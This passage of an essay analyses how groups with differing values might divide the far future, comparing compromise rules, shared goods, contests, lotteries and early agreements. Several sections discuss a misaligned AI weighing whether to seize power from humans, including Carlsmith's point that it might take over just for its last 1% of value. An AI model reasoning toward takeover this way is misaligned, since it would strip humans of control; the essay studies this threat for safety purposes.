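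Multiplying also doesn't protect fragile values from a bad compromise. If the groups must use one design everywhere and the width is 0.1, the product is highest at the midpoint, where each group gets 0.000004. The product is lower at either group's ideal, because one group's ideal is worth even less than 0.000004 to the other. If the groups can divide the galaxies instead, the product is highest when they do, and each gets 0.5. The options the groups allow themselves can therefore matter more than the formula.

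The two rules also differ most when values are linear. If each group's value is instead the square root of its share, a 51:49 weighted sum gives the hedonists 52% of the galaxies, because each group gains most from the first galaxies it receives.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, objects that the product rule can miss better deals when the calculation leaves out money. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 tokens, each worth $1 to Alice and $3 to Bob. The product rule gives each of them 50 tokens, worth $50 to Alice and $150 to Bob. If Bob instead took all the tokens and paid Alice $100, she would have $100 and he would have $200 in value net of the payment. Groups with cosmic ambitions could make a similar deal only if they had a means of payment that both valued.

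### What people consider a good compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule better matches people's judgements. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. Depending on the version, the proposals reduced the cost of a medical visit, the wait for an appointment or the travel time, or added years to people's lives. Participants chose the proposal they considered the "best compromise".

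In one scenario, a proposal saved one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another saved every group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 versus 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 versus 10,201).

The sum and product rules usually agree. Moore and colleagues generated 19,657 scenarios in which every outcome was 1, 51 or 101, and the rules disagreed in only 162 of them. When outcomes could be any whole number from 1 to 101, the rules disagreed about 17% of the time. The experiment focused on scenarios where the rules disagreed. Some participants saw only numbers, while others also saw charts. The proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area in an area chart, and the one with the highest product had the largest volume in a three-dimensional chart.

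| Condition | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 of 216 | 37 of 216 | 63 of 216 |
| Area chart | 165 of 216 | 26 of 216 | 25 of 216 |

Random guessing would have produced about 72 answers of each kind. The area chart result is more striking, because the chart displayed exactly the quantity that the sum maximises and people still moved towards the product. The participants who saw only numbers apparently found the task hard. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of their 132 answers picked it, compared with the 44 expected from guessing.

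Moore and colleagues also compared the product with two other rules that take fairness into account. One, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, judges each option only by how well the worst-off group does. The other adds up the benefits and subtracts a penalty for inequality. When these rules favored a different option from the product, participants preferred the product's choice, however large the inequality penalty.

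This is good evidence about what Americans, the only people surveyed, mean by a fair compromise, but weaker evidence that groups with linear values should maximise a product. Maximising a product is mathematically the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. A participant who thought that the first $50 off a medical bill helps more than the next $50 could therefore pick the proposal with the highest product while simply adding up welfare. This explanation doesn't apply to the hedonists, whose values are linear. The word "compromise" may also have led participants to think that everyone should get something.

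### Hybrid goods

Two groups can avoid arguing about weights if a single use of resources suits them both. Let q be the value that each group places on a future devoted entirely to this hybrid good. If the alternative is an equal division and each group considers the other's half worthless, both do better with the hybrid whenever q is above 0.5. With unequal shares, the larger group needs a higher q to agree. If the hedonists control 90% of the galaxies, they will agree only if the hybrid is worth more than 0.9 to them.

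Tomasik expects there to be room for compromise whenever two sets of values are not complete opposites. For example, people who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals can choose the methods that interfere least with nature, which deep ecologists want to protect for its own sake.

Good health is a successful hybrid good today. Hedonists value it, and so do people who think that wellbeing consists in satisfying one's preferences. But this agreement, like others, may not hold under strong optimisation. Forethought suggests that a life optimised for pleasure could resemble an undifferentiated state of bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

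A small calculation shows what a hybrid needs in order to work. Suppose a perfectly blissful mind takes one unit of resources, and so does a perfectly wise one. A mind that is both can use some components for both purposes, such as its memory and power supply. If a fraction h of each unit can serve both, the combined mind takes 2 − h units. Suppose also that each good loses a fraction i of its value because the two purposes get in each other's way. Then

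q = (1 − i)/(2 − h)

With no sharing and no interference, q is 0.5 and the hybrid is as good as dividing the galaxies equally. If h is 0.4 and i is 0.1, q is 0.56 and the hybrid is better. If i rises to 0.3, q falls to 0.44 and division is better. In general, the hybrid is better when i is less than half of h. For exacting views i is large, because they place very little value on bliss of slightly the wrong kind. Forethought therefore thinks two linear views with highly specific ideals are unlikely to find a good hybrid.

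The way value is distributed across possible designs is another obstacle. *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, an online essay, observes that someone optimising for several things at once can often score higher by concentrating on only some of them. Suppose there are a million possible designs, and the hedonists' scores for them are independent of the pluralists'. Each group's favourite is a one-in-a-million design. A design in the top thousandth for both groups is equally rare, since 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is one in a million, so the best hybrid will be roughly a one-in-a-thousand design for each.

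| Distribution of scores | One-in-a-million score | One-in-a-thousand score | Approximate q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on 0 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 0.65 |
| Half as many designs for each extra point | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Half as many designs for each doubling of the score | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The last row has a fat tail: a few designs are worth vastly more than the rest. Forethought expects the best uses of resources to follow this kind of pattern. If so, a hybrid would be nearly worthless compared with an equal division. However, the calculation depends on the scores being independent. If whatever makes a mind blissful also tends to make it wise, the best hybrid could be much better than the table suggests.

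Groups can also use different designs in different places. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), one person who cares about pleasure and another who cares about freedom each control a galaxy. Each can adjust their own society to include more of what the other values. If these adjustments reduce a galaxy's value to its owner by 2% and raise its value to the other person from 0 to 0.2, then, with each galaxy counting for half, each person's future is worth 0.49 + 0.10 = 0.59. This is true even though neither galaxy is worth more than 0.5 to both people. The trade is worthwhile whenever the adjustment adds more value for the other person than it removes for the owner.

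Similar views may have less to gain from trade than dissimilar ones, even though they might seem likely to find the best hybrids. Forethought calls this effect a "narcissism of small differences". In the earlier example, a temple can't honour both Annie's god and Bob's, but it can stand in a forest that Claudia wants to protect.

Two views may also gain little from trade because they are already similar. If Annie thought that worshipping Bob's god was 90% as good as worshipping her own, an equal division would already be worth 0.95 to her, and a perfect hybrid could add only 0.05. Small gains from trade can therefore mean either that two views are incompatible or that they hardly conflict.

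### Moral public goods

The more groups there are, the less each needs to value a shared use of resources for it to be better than dividing them. If N groups have equal shares and see no value in one another's territory, each gets 1/N from a division. A shared use that every group values above 1/N is therefore better for all of them. A hundred groups would double their value, from 0.01 to 0.02 each, by devoting all their galaxies to something each values at only 0.02. Such a use would be far from a hybrid good because no group values it highly.

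*Moral public goods are a big deal* applies this idea to people who care mostly about private projects. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Forethought traces the concept to Milton Friedman's 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom*. Friedman wrote that poverty relief benefited him equally whoever paid for it, so people might be willing to contribute only if everyone else did too.

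In Forethought's main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", whatever best satisfies the values they all share. Everyone values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and nobody values anyone else's simulations. If they act independently, they all simulate themselves, and each gets one unit of value. If they all switch to consensium, each gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth of a unit each, for a total of 1,000 units.

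On the scale used so far, each owner's future is now worth 0.001, a thousand times more than the 0.000001 it was worth when the galaxies were divided. That is still far from a mostly-great future for anyone whose ideal is a universe full of their own simulations.

A more detailed version of the model has 10 billion people and $100 trillion, with three things to buy at $1 per unit. Person i's utility is

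uᵢ = √xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where xᵢ is that person's spending on basics such as food and shelter, yᵢ is their spending on simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on consensium. Basics have diminishing returns, and the other two are linear. A dollar spent on simulations is worth 5 billion times as much to the buyer as a dollar spent on consensium.

If people act separately, each has $10,000 to spend. An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√xᵢ), which falls to 0.025 when xᵢ reaches 400. Each person therefore spends $400 on basics and the remaining $9,600 on simulations, for a utility of 20 + 240 = 260.

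Now suppose they all agree to spend the same amount on consensium. Everyone else matches each dollar a person contributes, so together they buy $10 billion of consensium. This adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person's utility, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. An extra dollar of basics adds less than 0.05 once xᵢ passes 100, so each person spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium. Each person's utility rises to 10 + 495 = 505.

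| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basics | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | nearly everything | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Consensium gets funding only if more than 5 billion people take part, because each of them values simulations 5 billion times as much as consensium. Forethought concludes that spreading power widely would be good, as long as people can still coordinate. The result also means that how altruistic people are matters less than what their altruism is directed at. Someone who cares only slightly about the shared good can support the same spending as someone who cares a great deal.

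### Getting everyone to pay

The agreement is hard to keep because each party gains by breaking it while the others keep it. In the example with a million galaxies, an owner who secretly goes back to simulations loses 0.001 units of value from consensium and gains one unit from the simulations. If all the owners do this, each loses the 1,000 units they had.

One possible remedy is an assurance contract, in which people pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires every signature, one stubborn or mistaken person can block it. If it requires 90%, people are tempted to let others sign. Forethought modelled 1,000 people who each value consensium 1% as much as their private good. In equilibrium, each signs with probability about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only a third of the time. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.001% as much, the contract almost never succeeds,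 although success would give each person a $900 benefit for $1.

Advanced technology might even make free-riding easier. Someone who expects such a contract could alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good. The organisers would then have no reason to include them, and others would pay for what they originally wanted. Forethought has not found a voluntary scheme that solves these problems and currently favours a government that can tax people to fund shared goods they vote for. But these taxes would also charge people who don't value those goods at all.

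Forethought also considers cooperation without a contract, based on evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If the universe contains vast numbers of people who reason alike, an owner's choice to fund consensium or to free-ride is evidence that many others are choosing the same. Even a dictator would then have a reason to fund the shared good. This argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how strongly the decisions of people who can never meet are correlated.

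The results also depend on people's preferences. Some people give a fixed fraction of their money to good causes and don't give more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. Coordination makes consensium cheaper for them, but they don't spend more on it. If private wants are easy to satisfy, a single ruler may fund more consensium than a large population would, because the ruler has only one person's wants to meet first.

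### Whether fragile values leave anything to share

Forethought's model assumes that consensium exists. Fragility makes this doubtful, because people who all say they value flourishing may mean slightly different things by it. Forethought itself points out that two classical utilitarians could agree on their whole theory and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. It sees no reason to expect the two to agree if there are no objective facts about which experiences are best.

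The bell curves from the midpoint example show how much groups can disagree and still value a shared good. Suppose a million groups have equal shares, and any two of their ideals are exactly 1 apart, each differing in its own direction. The design at the centre is about 0.71 away from every ideal. The table compares this design with an equal division, counting whatever each group values in the others' territories.

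| Width σ | Two groups: centre | Two groups: division | A million groups: centre | A million groups: division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000004 | 0.5 | 0.00000000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.000005 |

With a width of 0.2, two groups should divide the galaxies, but a million groups would each do about 400 times better by adopting the central design. With a width of 0.1, even a million groups should divide the galaxies. The central design is better only if the width exceeds about 0.45 with two groups, 0.13 with a million and 0.10 with 10 billion. A large number of groups can therefore make the central design the better choice when values are moderately fragile, but not when they are extremely fragile.

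The number of different value systems matters here, not the number of people. If half a million owners were hedonists and half a million were pluralists, the hedonists would all value one another's galaxies, and the million owners would be in the same position as two groups with half the future each.

Even with extremely fragile values, people could still have a shared good if one component of their values were exactly the same. The pluralists might care mostly about rich and varied lives but also give a little weight to the exact bliss the hedonists want. Forethought suggests this could happen if there are objective moral truths, because many people might then put at least some weight on whatever is impartially best. People may also find it easier to agree on what to prevent than on what to build. For example, they can jointly fund protection against extinction without agreeing on the ideal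 use of a galaxy.

A group's agreement that something is good doesn't make it valuable to outsiders. Forethought mentions coalitions that might fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers, or keep large regions of space as empty nature preserves. Someone who values neither could prefer that the coalitions' members had spent their resources on themselves.

Even when a universal shared good exists, people may prefer a narrower one. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a dollar of national benefit at 0.01 and a dollar of consensium at 0.0001, compared with 1 for a dollar spent on themselves. Pooling with a billion fellow nationalists makes each dollar they contribute worth 10 million to them, while pooling with all 10 billion people makes it worth only 1 million. The more fragile people's values are, the faster a good loses value to them as the coalition widens, and the smaller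 the coalitions they will want to join. Each coalition would then need its own galaxies, so the groups would again have to negotiate borders.

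## How to compare a compromise with an attempt to win

Every arrangement described so far, from separate territories to a shared design, has some value to each group. Before accepting one, a group can compare that value with what it could expect from a contest. The comparison at the start assumed that losing is worth nothing. More generally, a compromise that gives a group a share s is better for it than a contest when

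V(s) > (1 − c)(p + (1 − p)L)

As before, p is the group's chance of winning, an undamaged victory is worth 1, and the contest destroys a fraction c of the value whoever wins. V(s) includes the value the group places on everything outside its share. If the compromise is a mixed society, the value of that society replaces V(s). L is the value to the group of the other side's victory, written earlier as v or −d, so p + (1 − p)L is the average value of winning and losing, weighted by their chances.

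Suppose the hedonists have a 60% chance of beating the pluralists, the contest would destroy 20% of the value, and a pluralist victory is worth 0.25 as much to the hedonists as their own. The contest is worth 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.56 to them. If their value is linear, a share s of the galaxies is worth s + 0.25(1 − s), which exceeds 0.56 when s is above about 41%. Although they would probably win all the galaxies in a contest, they should therefore accept 42% of them.

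### Where the ranking reverses

Let V(s) = s^k, so that value is linear when k is 1 and more convex as k rises. At even odds, and with L = 0, an equal split is worth (1/2)^k and the contest is worth (1 − c)/2. The two are equal when

k = 1 + log₂(1/(1 − c))

If the contest destroys 10% of the value, it is better than an equal split once k exceeds about 1.15, where half the galaxies is worth 0.45. If it destroys half the value, k has to exceed 2. So when contests do little damage, a slightly convex view is enough to make fighting better than an equal split.

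This calculation treats c as a fraction of value. If c is instead the fraction of galaxies the contest destroys, a winner with convex values loses more than that fraction of the value. With k = 2, a winner left with 90% of the galaxies has 81% of the value.

| Fraction destroyed | Reversal point if the loss is in value | Reversal point if the loss is in galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
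| 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 2 | never |
| 0.75 | 3 | never |

A contest that destroys half the galaxies leaves the winner with no more than an equal split would have guaranteed, so no amount of convexity makes it worthwhile for a group that needs a large quantity of resources in one piece. The abolitionists, however, have a whole-world condition. A damaged universe without slavery still gives them what they want, so their c may be small even in a very destructive war.

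An unequal split can be acceptable to both sides when an equal one is not. Suppose again that the contest is at even odds and destroys 10% of the value. Hedonists with a k of 1.3 would reject half the galaxies but accept anything above 54%. Pluralists with linear values would accept anything above 45%, so both do better than fighting if the hedonists get 54.5% and the pluralists get 45.5%. If the hedonists' k is 2, they need 67%, and no division satisfies both sides. But if the pluralists' value is the square root of their share, they need only 20%, and a deal is possible even with hedonists whose k is 3.5.

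Tomasik makes a similar point by comparing compromise to insurance. The risk of one house burning down matters little to an insurance company but a great deal to the owner, so both gain from the policy. Likewise, a compromise is often attractive even if only one side dislikes risk.

If neither side dislikes risk and the contest destroys nothing, the smallest share of the future a group should accept in a compromise equals its chance of winning. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* applies this to a misaligned AI that has linear values and a 50% chance of taking control. Humans would have to offer it more than half the universe for cooperation to be its better option. The essay therefore suggests that companies train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would accept a smaller share.

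### Hostility and the willingness to gamble

On a linear view, detesting the other side's plans lowers the value of sharing and of gambling equally, as the coin-flip test showed, so it doesn't necessarily give someone more reason to fight. With L = −0.4, an equal split and an even chance of total victory or total defeat are both worth 0.3 to the hedonists. The contest is worth 10% less, or 0.27, so they should still share.

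If the hedonists hate the pluralists' plans so much that an equal split is worse than extinction, the contest can be better for them than the split. With L = −3, the split is worth −1 and the contest −0.9, because the contest destroys more of what the hedonists hate than of what they value. They still don't prefer gambling for its own sake, since a lottery at even odds that destroyed nothing would be worth −1, the same as the split. If fighting instead lowered the value of every outcome by 0.1, the contest would be worth −1.1 and the split would be better.

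Hostility narrows the range of acceptable deals. When L is 0, linear hedonists facing the contest above would accept any share over 45%. At L = −0.4 they need 48%, and at L = −1 they need 50%. If L is −1 for both groups, no division is strictly better than fighting for both. Liking the other side's plans widens the range. If L is 0.6, the hedonists should accept any share over 30%.

### Gains that don't depend on avoiding damage

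In Tomasik's main example, the contest destroys nothing, so all the gains from compromise come from the terms of the deal. Deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side values its own victory at 100 and its defeat at 0. If each side is equally likely to win, a contest is worth 50 to each.

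The welfarists could propose removing 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and replace other animals with robots or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that this would be worth about 60 to each side. The deal works because the welfarists mostly care how much suffering there is, while the ecologists care more about diversity and large, majestic animals than about how many animals there are.

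To show how the balance of power affects the terms, Tomasik supposes that the best available compromises lie on the curve

E = 100 − W²/100

where E is the value to the ecologists and W is the value to the welfarists. On this curve, the welfarists' first 50 points cost the ecologists only 25. Nash's bargaining solution picks the point where the product of the two sides' gains over fighting is largest.

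| Ecologists' chance of winning | Value of fighting to ecologists | Value of fighting to welfarists | Compromise for ecologists | Compromise for welfarists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | about 63 | about 61 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | about 88 | about 34 |

When power is split 80:20 in the ecologists' favor, the welfarists have a fifth of the power but get a third of what they want. They gain 14 points from the compromise, and the ecologists gain 8. The stronger side still gets much more, because each side can refuse any deal worth less to it than fighting. Tomasik admits that this conflicts with ordinary ideas of fairness but sees no way to avoid it.

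The comparison should also use the chances a group would have of winning if it kept competing, which may differ from its present popularity. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he would not settle early for a small concession. He compares this choice to start-up founders deciding whether to sell. Waiting can backfire, as it did for the online coupon company Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and had a market value below that by 2012.

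These gains depend on the curve bulging outwards. If one side wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and both have linear values, each extra paperclip means one fewer staple, so the curve is a straight line. The two sides then gain from compromise only what a contest would have destroyed. If value is fragile and the two sides must share one design, the curve can bend inwards, so that a halfway design gives each side, say, 25. Fighting is then better than that design, though it may still be worse than dividing the territory.

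### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Some groups have values so convex that they would rather fight than accept any division on offer. They can draw lots for the whole future instead. A lottery with the same odds as the contest is worth p + (1 − p)L, and the contest is worth (1 − c) times as much. As long as the lottery's value is positive, it is better for both sides. The shape of V does not matter, because neither option gives anyone a partial share.

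Fearon thought that when an issue seems indivisible, the cause is usually politics rather than the issue itself. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in theory have taken turns as king, but presumably nobody proposed this, because alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that no country could have made it work.

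*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) applies the argument for lotteries to every conflict, however complicated, that gives each side some chance of the prize and does some damage. The argument doesn't depend on Fearon's assumption that states don't like to gamble, since a state that likes to gamble can do so without going to war. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a lawsuit if their chances of winning are about the same as in court. But arbitration is useful only if the loser can't then go to court.

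### When a lottery fails

The loser of a draw, like the loser of an arbitration, may refuse to accept the result. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on advanced AI systems, gives the example of two countries that draw lots for an indivisible holy site. The loser has no reason to give up the site unless something binds it to the result. In the example of the hedonists and pluralists, each side expects 0.5 before the draw. Afterwards, the loser gets nothing by accepting the result, while an attack is still worth 0.45. Both sides can foresee this, so they may not hold the draw at all.

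A division is easier to keep than a lottery. If the hedonists and the pluralists both have linear values and half the galaxies each, each side compares the 0.5 it has with the 0.45 it could expect from trying to win, and leaves the other alone out of self-interest. This works while the balance of power lasts. Groups that get little from a share have the most need for a lottery, so they also need the most outside enforcement. They might give their weapons to a trusted third party before the draw, or arrange for the draw itself to transfer control of them. They could also let the loser keep its home galaxy. The winner would give up one part in 20 billion and the loser would have something to lose, though this wouldn't satisfy a winner with a whole-world condition.

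Large advantages from attacking first can undermine even a fair division. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. The prospect of repeated dealings, which usually encourages cooperation, doesn't help here because a dead victim can't retaliate. Suppose a surprise attack would raise the hedonists' chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If the conflict destroys 10% of the value, attacking is worth 0.54 to them and keeping the peace is worth 0.5. The pluralists have the same incentive to attack first.

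Agreements can also break down because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the groups are evenly matched, but the hedonists expect the pluralists' chance of winning to rise by Δ. If the hedonists fight now, they get 0.45. If they wait, the pluralists will eventually demand at least 0.9 × (0.5 + Δ), which leaves the hedonists with at most 0.55 − 0.9Δ. Waiting is worse for them if Δ is more than about 0.11. The pluralists would willingly promise never to use their new strength, but they would do better by breaking that promise once they were stronger.

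Powell derives the general condition for when a declining side attacks. If both sides care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, it attacks when Δ(1 − c) is greater than c, where Δ is the size of the shift in power and c is the share of everything that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy half of everything, no shift in power is large enough to justify attacking.

Powell also points out that peace keeps using resources, because each side may have to maintain enough force to deter the other indefinitely. If the hedonists had to use more than 10% of their half to guard the border, the compromise would be worth less to them than the 0.45 they could expect from a contest.

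A fair draw also requires the groups to agree about the odds. If a contest would destroy 10% of the value and each group thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each values the contest at 0.54 and turns down both a fair coin flip and an equal split. With that loss, no lottery can satisfy both groups if their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 111%.

Fearon argues that fully rational leaders could disagree in this way only if they had different information. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, for example, Japan's chief of staff put his country's chance of victory at fifty-fifty, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much their own army had improved. They had no convincing way to tell the Russians this, and revealing their plans would have made it harder to win. Clifton suggests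 that AI systems might get around such problems by letting copies of themselves inspect one another and report only what a bargain requires.

Better ways of making binding promises would solve some of these problems but could create others. The hedonists might irrevocably commit to accepting only a draw weighted by military strength, while the pluralists commit to accepting only one weighted by population. If neither knew what the other would do, they could end up fighting even though both would have preferred either draw to war. Clifton proposes fallback commitments, in which the parties agree to try a second procedure if their first demands conflict. A few parties might also refuse every peaceful option, out of spite or because they would rather punish an opponent forever than settle for less than they demanded.

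### Agreeing while the odds are uncertain

It may matter whether two groups make a deal before they know who would win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers agreements that are possible only while both sides remain uncertain. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. In the essay's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive lead during a period of very rapid AI progress. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1.

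The essay assumes that both countries care about orders of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this logarithmic scale, an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit is as good as a guaranteed 100. An agreement to share equally would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

The surplus from a deal is what remains after each side has received just enough to make it indifferent between the deal and the gamble. At even odds, the two sides need 200 units between them, which leaves 9,800. The surplus shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable:

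| Stronger side's chance of winning | Surplus as a fraction of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Suppose the odds are even today, and tomorrow's news will give one country or the other a 90% chance of winning. Whichever country it favours, the surplus will fall from 98% to 60%. Forethought proves that the surplus can be expected to shrink whatever the starting odds, provided the two sides share the same estimates and update them rationally. A country that is already ahead may want to wait for better terms, but the weaker one can offer it a larger share of today's surplus to sign now. An equal division is acceptable to both as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

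All this depends on both sides having concave values. If value is linear, each side demands a share equal to its chance of winning, so the demands add up to 100% whatever the odds. Compromise then saves only what the contest would have destroyed, and the groups lose nothing by waiting until just before they would fight. If each group's value is the square of its share, uncertainty makes a division harder. Leaving aside the cost of fighting, the two groups demand 70.7% each at even odds, or 141% in total, and 126% in total when one side has a 90% chance of winning. These groups should seek an early lottery instead of a division.

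Uncertainty about the total amount of resources also creates room for deals. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob each have an even chance of ending up with 100 units or 10. Annie's value is linear in resources and Bob's is logarithmic. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if resources are plentiful, and Annie agrees to pay him 8 if they are scarce. Annie's expected holdings rise from 55 units to 66. Bob has less on average, but his new prospects are as good to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6. People with cosmic ambitions could gain influence by insuring everyone else through deals like this.

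Forethought discusses several ways to enforce an agreement between great powers. The powers could expand at the same rate and watch each other closely, so that neither could win everything by cheating once. They could agree on only the next 20 years or so and then renegotiate, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. They could also build a joint military force, run by AI systems that both sides trust to uphold the deal. Expanding at the same rate suits a division, because both sides keep the power to retaliate, but a lottery that leaves the loser with nothing would need something more like the joint force. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

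The main objection to early deals is that people may sign away the future before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought considers safeguards such as a cap on how much of their future resources people can trade away, perhaps 10%, and rules for cancelling agreements that were clearly unwise when people made them. A cap would limit the damage from bad deals, but unless it applied only to individuals, it would also prevent two powers from dividing everything evenly.

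### Making defeat less bad

Groups can also discourage a contest by making peace more attractive to whoever might start one. Carlsmith develops this idea for an AI deciding whether to seize power from humans. If the AI's values are fragile, it may consider a future run by humans almost worthless, so even a small chance of success could justify an attempt. If humans care about what the AI wants, or credibly promise it a share of power, it has less to gain from seizing power.

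The same reasoning applies to the hedonists if the pluralists are on course to control everything. Suppose the hedonists would get L by accepting this peacefully, and a contest would destroy 10% of the value. The middle column of the table shows how likely they must be to win before a contest becomes the better option, if losing still gives them L less the damage. The last column shows the same threshold if losing leaves them with nothing.

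| Value of accepting pluralist control | Chance needed if losers are still treated well | Chance needed if losers get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any |
| 0.2 | 3% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 89% |
| 0.9 | never worth it | never worth it |

If the pluralists care about the hedonists' values for their own sake, they may treat the hedonists well even after a failed attack. Their care makes a contest less tempting, but it also makes defeat less frightening. For the same value of L, a share of power that the hedonists would forfeit by attacking deters them much more strongly. Carlsmith notes that institutions and binding commitments can achieve much of what kindness would, so the pluralists don't have to care about hedonism to give hedonists a reason to keep the peace.

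The hedonists have to be able to believe the offer, because a promise the pluralists could withdraw at any time adds little to L. They also have to value what is offered. If their values are fragile, control of a few galaxies may be worth more to them than the pluralists' best attempt to create bliss.

How much the pluralists have to offer depends on the curvature of the other side's values. A group with everyday values might be almost fully satisfied with 1% of the galaxies, so the pluralists would have to give up little to make peace with it. To raise L to 0.5 for linear hedonists who place no value on what the pluralists keep, the pluralists would have to give up half of everything. They can't use territory to win over a group that places no value on a partial share, but a treaty like the abolitionists' ban on slavery might work.

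Even a generous offer may not be enough if winning is easy. Carlsmith points out that an AI that could take over with almost no risk or loss might do so even if a human-run future already gave it 99% of what it wanted, just to get the last 1%. Peace would then depend on whether the AI objected to taking power by force, or to ruling without anyone's consent.

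## How doubt about one's own values changes the comparison

So far, each group has judged the future by the values it holds now. But the hedonists may be wrong about what matters. Suppose they fill every galaxy with the experience they consider best. If value is fragile and that experience differs slightly from the best one, their future is worth almost nothing, for the same reason that a rival's future looks worthless to them.

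Let r be the chance that the hedonists' values are right, and suppose that wrong values produce nothing of worth. An undamaged victory is then worth r instead of 1. If r is 0.3, the even-odds contest that destroys 10% of the value is worth 0.135 instead of 0.45, and an equal split is worth 0.15 instead of 0.5. Both fall by the same proportion, so doubt alone doesn't change which option is better. Doubt matters when other groups might be right where the hedonists are wrong, because sharing leaves some galaxies with those groups.

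What it means to be right depends on one's view of morality. Moral realists believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Subjectivists believe that what is best depends on a person's attitudes, so it can differ from person to person. In the simplest version of subjectivism, your present preferences are the standard, so they can't be wrong. In more sophisticated versions, the standard is what you would prefer after learning the facts and thinking carefully, and you can be badly wrong about that now.

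### How far distrust can go

In the 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks how far the fragility argument extends. People usually make the argument about AI, but it sets no threshold for how different the goals have to be, so it doesn't obviously exclude other humans.

Yudkowsky thinks a future without boredom, or one spent in simulated worlds, would lose nearly all its value, yet some of Carlsmith's friends endorse such futures. Classical and negative utilitarians often think alike and read the same blogs. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, whose overriding aim is to reduce suffering, would leave it empty.

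Carlsmith also has trouble seeing why the usual explanation of how AIs would go wrong applies only to AIs. According to that explanation, an AI starts with messy motives and makes them more coherent by reflecting on them. Failed predictions correct its false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects its goals, so reflection could lead it to almost any goals. Humans also have messy motives and reflect on them. Their motives start closer to one another's than to an AI's, but nobody has shown that they start close enough for reflection to lead people to similar values.

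The same reasoning applies to a person's own future. Someone who reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion may end up with slightly different values, and not because of any good argument. If small differences are disastrous, they can safely trust only their present self, and not a later one, with control of the galaxies. Carlsmith presents several common assumptions as leading toward this conclusion, though he doesn't accept it or attribute it to Yudkowsky. The assumptions are that smart agents seek power, that they will optimise intensely, that value is fragile, and that no moral facts constrain reflection. Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to weaken one of these or show that people's values converge.

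The inference from other people's values to those of one's later self is weaker than it seems. Every change of values is a loss only under the simplest form of subjectivism. On the other accounts, a later self who has learned something may be closer to the right values than the present self is.

There are also reasons to distrust the present self. Forethought's essay collection *Better Futures* points out that someone who gains great power may give in to temptation, lose their judgement among yes-men, or come to care about different things. They may even be wrong about their motives now, since evolution could have favoured people who sincerely believe they would rule well but look after themselves once in power. Applied consistently, this distrust counts against making anyone dictator, including oneself.

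### Whether reflection would bring people together

One answer to Carlsmith's worry is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong, convenient and so far undefended hypothesis. Forethought examines it at length and also doubts it.

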